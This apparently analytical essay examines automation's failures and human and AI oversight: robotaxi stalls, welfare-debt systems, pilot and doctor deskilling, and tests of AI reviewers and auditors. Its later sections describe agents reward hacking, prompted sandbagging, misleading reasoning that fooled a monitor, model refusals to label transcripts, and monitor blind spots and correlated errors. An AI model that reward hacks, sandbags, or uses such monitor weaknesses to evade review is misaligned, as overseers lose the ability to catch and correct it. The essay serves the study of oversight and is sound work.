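Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City officials have described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car could make several stops, and some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself.

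The rest were more serious. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff said that in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond.

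Human drivers also hesitate when traffic lights are out, but 829 taxi drivers could each have decided what to do without waiting for a central team to answer. Waymo's cars had made driving safer on average, but they had also made the city's traffic more dependent on one team's spare capacity, and so worse at coping with surprises.

Replacing human drivers with software still looks worthwhile on the record so far. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which far outweighs a few blocked emergency vehicles. A larger fleet that stalled after an earthquake might change that, but a per-mile average is little help in estimating how likely such a stall is.

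Waymo's main fixes reduce how often the cars need people. An alert now warns the company of a sudden rise in requests from cars about dark traffic signals, so it can monitor the problem sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank urgent problems. But at a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when the company would expand its capacity to respond.

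The software fixes reach the whole fleet at once, but they mainly prepare it for another power cut. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

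California also barred Waymo from its freeways that month. The state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incidents near one such site had involved no injuries or collisions. The crash comparison can't show whether the ban was justified, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. Human drivers also get stuck in floods and take wrong turns into roadworks, but the news reports give no figures for how often. Still, a run of different problems within a year suggests that Waymo has been better at fixing known weaknesses than at adapting to new ones.

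### Separating the causes

"Automation failed" is too vague a verdict on these cases, because each mixes several sources of harm:

| Case | Rule or policy | Obstacles to complaint | Missing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Managers accepted more wrong removals | Few, since appeals had extra resources | Reviewers who would have cleared harmless videos |
| MiDAS | Averaged wages; a penalty of 400% | Poor notice, so people missed deadlines | Investigators who could have asked about intent |
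| Robodebt | Averaged income; savings targets; ignored legal advice | No phone number; old addresses | Officers who would have checked with employers |
| Waymo | A confirmation rule made for a smaller fleet | A slow emergency line | Drivers who could have moved the cars |

In Michigan and Australia, staff handled some cases under the new rules, which partly shows what would have happened if people had stayed and everything else had been the same. Many of those cases still went wrong. The averaging rule therefore accounts for much of the harm, and restoring staff without changing it would have left many people facing false accusations or debts.

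The policies were also more hostile than a mistake in a formula would have been. Australia added a 10% penalty to debts without evidence that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. Michigan's penalty was four times the amount of the alleged fraud. Poor notice and missing phone numbers then kept errors in place that a conversation might have corrected.

Waymo is the clearest case of harm from removing people. Treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop was a sound rule, and nobody was trying to recover money from the public. The cars blocked the road because nobody on board could move them and the people who could help were busy elsewhere. At YouTube, removing people explains only part of the harm. Its reviewers would have caught many of the wrong removals, but its managers had also decided to tolerate more of them.

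### What carries over to AI reviewers

The error rates from these cases do not apply to current AI models. Robodebt's software applied fixed rules, and the commission called it "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A current language model could read a recipient's note that a job had ended in March and see why an annual average was misleading. It could also write to the employer, if the department allowed it to. YouTube's classifiers from 2020 are an equally poor guide to how well current models judge a video or a coding agent's command.

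Reading context is not enough, though. Michigan's investigators could read context, and the agency still reversed 44% of the findings they had handled. If a company's written policy treats a bad proxy as proof, an AI reviewer that follows it faithfully will repeat the mistake in every case at once. Like Robodebt's frontline staff, a reviewer that spots the flaw needs a way to report it to someone who can change the policy.

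Waymo's experience with its remote team applies more directly to AI oversight. Copies of one AI reviewer tend to respond alike, so an unfamiliar situation may lead them all to refer cases to people at the same time. A team large enough for an average day could then fall behind within an hour, leaving paused agents waiting for an answer, as Waymo's cars did.

Less reassuringly, these faults came to light through the people they affected. Creators complained about lost videos, claimants hired lawyers, and firefighters found cars in their way. A developer will likewise complain when an AI reviewer blocks a harmless command. But if the reviewer allows a harmful command, nobody will complain until the damage shows, and when agents work inside an AI company there may be no outsider who can see it. YouTube could count its 161,000 reinstated videos because their owners came forward. To estimate how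 many harmful videos its software had missed, someone would have had to watch a random sample of what stayed online.

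## How supervising automation changes people's attention and skill

A company that cannot rely on outsiders to report what its AI reviewers miss depends on its own staff to notice. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that supervising a machine would erode people's ability to do so. Psychologists and doctors have since tested this in laboratories, flight simulators and hospitals. Their results look contradictory until one separates three effects:

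| Effect | Who is most at risk | Ability it mainly weakens | What counters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention lapses | Anyone with other work to do | Monitor | An active part in the task |
| A skill decays | Experts who have stopped practising | Respond | Practice without the machine |
| A skill never develops | Newcomers | Learn | Doing the work by hand first |

The last row concerns learning because people who have never done a job will struggle to draw the right lesson when it goes wrong.

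### Missing the faults of a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple desktop flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 people. The volunteers kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges for faults. They also had to catch any faults the computer missed. There were 16 faults every ten minutes. The computer always caught 14 of them for some volunteers and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

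People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose computer was consistent caught far fewer in every ten-minute block after the first. Whether the consistent computer was good or bad made no significant difference. People grew inattentive even when it missed 7 out of 16 faults, as long as it did so consistently. For the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching faults. The people used to a consistent computer then improved, but they still did worse than the others.

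In the 1993 paper, however, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught faults very efficiently, regardless of how the computer behaved. The lapse therefore seems to come from where people choose to look when they have several tasks. Some volunteers in the 1992 study may simply have followed instructions, since the experimenters had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel. They also had to supervise the gauges, but a machine was already doing that job, so a sensible person would neglect it in favor of the other two.

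A developer who answers permission prompts while writing something else is much like the volunteers who had other tasks besides watching gauges. Someone whose only job is to read flagged cases is more like the volunteers who only watched gauges, and might do better. But those volunteers had several faults to find in every session, while a dangerous command may appear once in thousands of commands. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected inattention would also be a problem with machines that are 99% reliable, but did not test one.

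The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that this kind of inattention affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. It also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's wrong advice. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

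Some of this may have little to do with machines. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, describe an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. If the effect doesn't depend on the source, replacing an AI reviewer's recommendation with a colleague's would not make the recipient more sceptical.

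### Taking over from the machine

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to work out what is going on. In one laboratory experiment, an expert system handled a navigation task and then failed. People who understood the situation poorly when it failed took longer to decide what to do. The experimenters thought the most likely reason for this poor understanding was that people had been receiving answers passively instead of working them out. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. For that reason, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined ways of sharing a task between a person and a computer, whereas earlier work had mostly given the task to one or the other.

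But taking over is not always hard. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 young adults repeatedly did a task by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do it for ten, and then took it back. Six others were a comparison group. Performance did not measurably drop when people returned to manual control, and while the computer handled one task, they often did better at the others. With only six people assigned to each automated task, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop.

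The kind of task probably matters more. A person can resume steering a target with a joystick as soon as they see where it is, but a developer who takes over from a coding agent in its sixth hour has to learn what it did in the first five. Taking over should therefore require more effort when there is more earlier work to understand, and a good record of that work should reduce the effort.

Even over ten minutes, people missed a lot of what the automation did. The experimenters had added small irregularities to its behaviour, such as a slow drift of the target. Afterwards the volunteers reported half of these in the steering task and only a quarter in the busier fuel task.

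### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they are a good group to study for lost skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full simulator. A co-pilot working with the experimenters carried out the pilots' orders but gave no advice.

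The 16 pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the automation off. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on and 15% when flying entirely by hand, which is not a significant difference. They did worst with part of the automation on. When they had to abandon a landing, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds if they moved the controls themselves while the computer managed the engines and showed them where to steer, compared with 6% without that help.

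The pilots' thinking skills had suffered more. The researchers had them navigate with older radio equipment, which does not track the aircraft's progress for them. They had all trained on it but no longer practised with it. Nearly all could work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the flight. Seven misjudged where to break off the approach, three went below the minimum permitted height, and six took the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

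The researchers then secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and made three instruments go wrong:

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their height |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 flew off course |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

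Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault. Their main difficulty was working out which reading to believe and acting on it in time. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters drifted from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, pilots could not find a correct one by cross-checking, and half of them set off the stall warning four or more times.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along in their heads while the computer navigates, and lose them if they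 "set it and forget it".

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The sample was only sixteen volunteers, and the pilots who daydream most may always have been the weaker navigators. Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, so there is no measure of what they lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, had them stop flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their procedural thinking declined. This matches the later result, although the pilots in the 1971 experiment had stopped flying altogether.

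Checking an AI agent depends on keeping track of a long process, knowing what should come next and deciding which of two conflicting signs to believe, and hardly at all on hand-eye skill. If the pilots are a guide, these mental skills fade first.

Practice can also fail to help if it is the wrong kind. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument failures did no better at any of the three faults than pilots who didn't. Steve Casner, the NASA psychologist who led the study, had found something similar in earlier work with Richard Geven and Kent Williams, described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Airline pilots practise a standard set of emergencies and usually know which one is coming. When the same kinds of event came without warning, pilots handled them worse and their responses varied widely. Unpredictable and varied training has since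 helped pilots cope with unexpected situations in a simulator.

In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues tested how 22 airline crews handled a series of surprises. One was an invented fault in the automatic thrust system, so no manual described it. The crews that performed well moved regularly between immediate control of the aircraft and their longer-term plans. The study did not compare crews with more and less exposure to automation, so it doesn't show whether automation reduces this skill.

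### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who use these systems perform without them.

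Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients examined without AI. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

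The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The later group of patients was somewhat younger and included more men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas, while men have more. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they had not assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so a seasonal change or an unmeasured difference between the patients could explain part of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this study.

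The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had reallocated their skill, for instance by spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. That need not be harmful as long as hospitals maintain the skills they need when the AI fails. But this shift should have improved something else, and the measures in the Polish study don't show an improvement. In their reply, three of the study's researchers call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

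A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
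|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Afterwards, their performance was not significantly different from at the start, once the researchers had allowed for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors hardly changed, with three of the six getting better and three getting worse.

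This trial could have missed a small decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, even allowing for the different measure.

Both results may be right. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the rest of the Norwegian team point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. In an experiment that both sides cite, doctors moved their eyes over less of the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's box may search less thoroughly on days without it, then recover once the AI is permanently removed. In that case, the Polish study found a change in how doctors used their attention, not a loss of skill.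 This would also explain how doctors with 28 years' experience could get worse in three months. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have had nothing to unlearn, because the AI had never helped them and they may have largely ignored it.

The Polish arrangement is more relevant to AI oversight. Companies are unlikely to stop using their AI reviewers for months at a time, so the people who back up the reviewers will use them nearly every day and will need their own judgement when the AI fails. A decline that lasts only while the AI is in use would therefore be permanent in practice.

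### Beginners who learn with AI

Beginners are a separate worry because they have no earlier skill to recover. The limited evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others, and found more of the flat growths that are easy to overlook.

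Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to look carefully. The trainees spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though timings were missing for over a third of patients. The result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because only six doctors treated them. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to their training, and one unusually good doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap.

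Newcomers who work faster with AI may not be learning faster. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support staff, in which those with two months' experience and an AI assistant performed about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The researchers who ran the study interpret this as a sign of quicker learning. But the staff still had the assistant when their performance was measured, so a newcomer who had learned nothing and copied its suggestions could have produced the same figures. A test without the assistant, like the one the young doctors took, would show how much the newcomers had learned.

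The good result in colonoscopy may also not carry over to programming. The on-screen box shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still handles the instrument, examines the growth and decides what it is. A coding agent can write a whole program while a beginner watches. Any harm to learning probably depends on how much of the work the AI leaves for the learner.

### People who supervise AI agents

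Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply research of this kind to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of agents have to pursue their own goals while they approve actions, follow a long plan and foresee side effects. Parasuraman's volunteers missed faults in similar conditions, when they had several jobs to do at once. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models that careless work is acceptable. That would damage a company's ability to learn as well as to monitor.

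This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from aviation, medicine and chatbots. Its most direct evidence is research on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are risky, but a busy developer might take them on the first day, so they don't show that supervising agents makes people worse at it. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people on the same kinds of planted fault before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who had spent those months writing code themselves.

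If Mitchell and colleagues are right about the decline, the kind of human oversight that automation is replacing is hard to defend. The Claude Code users who approved nearly every prompt had other work to do and an agent that was usually harmless, so the laboratory results predict that they would miss things. Leaving them at the prompt would not have preserved their attention. The experiments are evidence against passive supervision, whether a company calls it automation or human oversight, so they do not support keeping people clicking "yes".

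An inattentive supervisor may still be better than none. If a machine catches 14 faults out of 16 and a supervisor catches only a quarter of the rest, together they catch 14.5 on average. That is a small gain for a person's full working day, but it could be worth the wages if the faults are serious enough. The gain disappears if the machine's designers or the supervisor's colleagues take less care because they believe somebody is checking. The studies of pilots and doctors can't settle whether a passive supervisor is better than none, because they compare people who have help from automation with people who work without it.

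The objection also doesn't show that automated oversight avoids the problem. An AI reviewer that settles most cases itself still passes some to people, who now supervise a more consistent system than the developers did and see less of the underlying work. Their attention is as likely to lapse as that of the people they replaced, and they are more likely to lose skill. A company can avoid this by giving them something active to do, such as investigating samples of agents' work from scratch, or by designing its system so that it doesn't depend on them.

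Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators applies to these studies too. The Polish doctors learned to find polyps long before they had AI, and the 747 pilots had all once trained on the old radio equipment. Testing such people can reveal lapses of attention and some loss of skill, but it can't show what successors who have only ever supervised will be able to do.

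## Tests that compare AI reviewers with human reviewers

Anthropic has measured how well people and AI reviewers check single commands, and other researchers have tested AI reviewers on complete records of agents' work. Most of the results favour the AI reviewers, but nearly all of them concern foreseen hazards, because someone has to think of a hazard before planting it in a test or labelling it in a record.

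### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer does not receive the agent's explanations or command results. When Anthropic added them in tests, the reviewer became worse at catching agents that overreached. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions users had clearly requested, so Anthropic kept users' messages in the reviewer's input.

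More than twenty default rules list actions to block, such as sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs, or changing shared systems without review. An organisation can edit these rules, but the instructions for judging consent are the same for everyone. Under those instructions, anything the agent decided to do by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it.

Anthropic measured the error rates of the reviewer's quick first stage, and of both stages together, on commands from its own employees' work:

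| | Harmless commands blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous commands missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage alone would have stopped about 850 of 10,000 ordinary commands. Adding the second stage reduced that to about 40, but raised the number of dangerous commands missed from about three to about nine out of 52.

A person is brought in after the reviewer blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session. This limit doesn't help when the reviewer allows a dangerous command, because allowed commands don't count towards it.

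### 1,053 planted commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it had hired through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its AI reviewer.

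People stopped 143 of the commands and the AI stopped 937. Anthropic also reported that the AI stopped 800 that people had approved, and that people stopped 6 that the AI allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the AI and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The AI alone stopped 89.0%, so human review would have added about half a percentage point.

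People stopped fewer of the commands that the AI allowed than their overall rate would suggest. They stopped 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they should have stopped about 16 of the 116 that the AI allowed. If every trial were independent, a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that got past the AI were therefore probably harder for people too. But if many testers saw the same few commands, one or two hard ones could explain the whole shortfall.

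This overlap reduced the number of catches by about ten. Inattention reduced it far more, since independent reviewers who stopped half of all dangerous commands would have added about 58.

Fatigue explains only part of the inattention, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command while they were still fresh. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, a decline roughly consistent with the laboratory studies of monitoring. Even if they had stayed at 17% throughout, they would have stopped only about 180 dangerous commands.

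On these figures, keeping a person at the prompt as a second check seems to take a lot of time for each extra dangerous command caught. People caught one extra command for every 175 dangerous ones. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer, one extra catch would take about 175,000 prompts, or roughly 240 hours. That could still be worth it for commands that might destroy a company, but hardly for routine ones.

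Unlike developers working on their own projects, the testers had no work to lose and couldn't know that an "old" database was still in use. A developer with a month of work at risk might look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and Anthropic had picked commands that were easy to recognise as dangerous, so they may have caught more than developers would in ordinary work. Nobody has measured either bias.

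The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's 0.4% figure makes it unlikely that the AI got its score this way, but that figure comes from a different set of commands, and there is no equivalent figure for the testers.

Anthropic designed the test, sells the product and was about to make the AI reviewer the default, so it had reasons to want this result. A slightly slanted choice of commands could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but it could easily account for the half point that people added, which is the number that matters for adaptive capacity. The experiment measured how well people and the AI respond to hazards that the AI's designers had largely written rules for. Anthropic has not described the six commands that only people stopped, and someone should read them all. They may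 have been ordinary deletions that six attentive testers happened to notice, or hazards that no rule covered, the kind that resilience engineers worry about no longer catching.

### Dangerous commands from real work

The 52 dangerous commands in Anthropic's earlier test came from real sessions. The reviewer missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the experiment. With so few cases, the true miss rate on such commands could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, so it isn't clear that the real commands were harder to catch. The 17% may also be slightly too low, because Anthropic used the same 52 commands when it tuned the first stage.

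Anthropic built the set from commands that employees had refused at the prompt or that someone had flagged afterwards. People working on their own projects had therefore noticed these dangers, and the AI reviewer would have let about nine of them through. This is evidence that attentive users catch things the AI misses, but it doesn't show how often, because a dangerous command that nobody noticed never entered the set. Anthropic concedes that for anyone who carefully checks every action, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression".

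The two tests are compatible if only a few people are careful at permission prompts. Anthropic also tested people on single commands, which Claude Code users reject less often than plans (3% versus 39%). The higher rate for plans doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more dangers in them, because people also reject plans that are merely clumsy. A better comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan for half the participants and in a single command for the other half.

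### AI auditors that read whole transcripts

Other tests measure how well AI reviewers monitor agents by giving them full records of the agents' work. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), made for such tests, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 of the transcripts by hand.

METR focused mainly on two kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means cheating on a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. The dataset has 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR also looked for unprompted sandbagging but found none, so it told a model to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of that instruction from the first model's reasoning.

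In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's 2025 test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. When each auditor was set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. METR's best monitors had caught 80% to 90% of misconduct.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers thought a different prompt would probably have changed that, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that upgraded its AI auditor could run into the same problem and would need someone to notice the refusals.

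These scores measure agreement with human reviewers, so they cannot show that an AI auditor is better than a person. If an auditor found misconduct that the reviewers had missed, its finding would count as a false alarm and lower its score. METR found its examples of reward hacking partly by looking for implausible scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", so the dataset probably lacks misconduct that those methods would miss. METR warns that the sandbagging examples are often obvious, and that a good score is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real dangers.

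An auditor's results also depend on what information it has. METR's monitors were much better at detecting sandbagging when they had access to the agent's reasoning, because an agent that deliberately underperforms may leave no sign of it in its work. Access to the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking.

In another case, seeing the agent's reasoning made an AI reviewer less effective. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an incident report in which Anthropic had used an AI to search more than 140,000 transcripts and missed the behaviour it was looking for. The agent's reasoning treated its surroundings as a simulation, and the AI reviewer accepted that. The reviewer flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it had the reasoning, and about 50% when it had only the commands and their results. Hall and Thompson recount that METR noticed a similar weakness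 during the Hugging Face investigation. One of the models helping the investigators often uncritically took the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

An agent's reasoning therefore seems to help a reviewer when it reveals what the agent intends, and to mislead the reviewer when the agent has the facts wrong. A company could cover both cases by running one reviewer that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, but it would still have to decide which to believe when they disagree. A person with access to the actual system is well placed to decide.

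### False alarms at scale

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds tolerable until the number of transcripts grows. Companies that use AI monitors on their internal agents typically have people examine what the monitors flag, as *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misconduct, and its auditor catches 98% of those:

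- 1,000 transcripts are bad, and the auditor flags 980 of them.
- 99,000 are harmless, and the auditor flags 5% of them, or 4,950.

The staff receive 5,930 flagged transcripts, of which about one in six is a real problem. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 1,000 hours of reading. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Bad transcripts | Share of bad ones caught | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are true |
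|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 5% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.4% | 830 | 396 | 68% |

The last row uses the error rates of Claude Code's reviewer. Those rates are for single commands, so the row illustrates the trade-off and does not predict how that reviewer would do on transcripts. In the middle row, a person would read about fifty flagged transcripts to find one real problem. That person would be in much the same position as a developer answering permission prompts, and would probably start dismissing flags out of habit.

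One remedy is a second AI that checks the flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a system in which one model helped write a detailed description of each kind of misconduct and people corrected the descriptions. Another company's model then acted as a sceptic on the most serious cases. A sceptic reduces false flags but will also dismiss some correct ones, as the second stage of Claude Code's reviewer does.

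The 20 bad transcripts that the auditor missed are a harder problem because they lie among 94,070 that nobody has a reason to open. Someone who read a random sample of 1,000 of these transcripts would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding even one. Random checks are good at revealing common mistakes, but a rare one could go on for a long time before a sample included it.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. These estimates are more reliable for common misconduct than for rare misconduct. In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of transcripts, and an analyst who knows both error rates can calculate the true figure of 1%. If the false-positive rate is really 6% but the analyst still believes it is 5%, the same calculation gives about 2%, twice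 the true figure. A new model or a new kind of task could easily shift the false-positive rate by one percentage point.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Adding more reviewers compensates well for an imperfect one if they make different mistakes, but AI models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

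*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend: models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher against an answer key (51% to 41%). A judge that shares a model's false belief will mark the resulting error as correct.

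Both studies used models that are now old, but newer ones have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarise a panel of *n* judges by how many independent judges would provide the same amount of evidence. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, that number is:

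n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each prompted in two styles. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, even though each was built by a different company.

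The three judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two judges each got 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong and their errors were independent, the second would also be wrong on about 6 of the first one's 80 mistakes. At 7.7 times that rate, it would be wrong on about 49 and could correct only the other 31.

Voting then helps less than one might expect. On a set of safety questions, the three judges averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. On general questions, adding the five open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, and made the majority slightly more accurate. But the three best judges scored 93.3% on the same questions, compared with 91.5% for the larger panel, so a company may have to choose between the most accurate panel and the most varied one.

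Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the researchers will record a shared error. Wrong labels could account for much of the recorded error in judges that disagree with the labels only 8% of the time. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, and the correlation hardly changed, but they measured difficulty with the weaker models, which would not reveal a wrong label. New experts could settle this by re-examining the questions that all the best judges "failed".

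*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge went wrong in the same places, and that using more expensive versions did not fix this. The possible causes it lists include disagreement among the human raters, shared training, and judges reading the instructions too literally, but its data could not show which were responsible.

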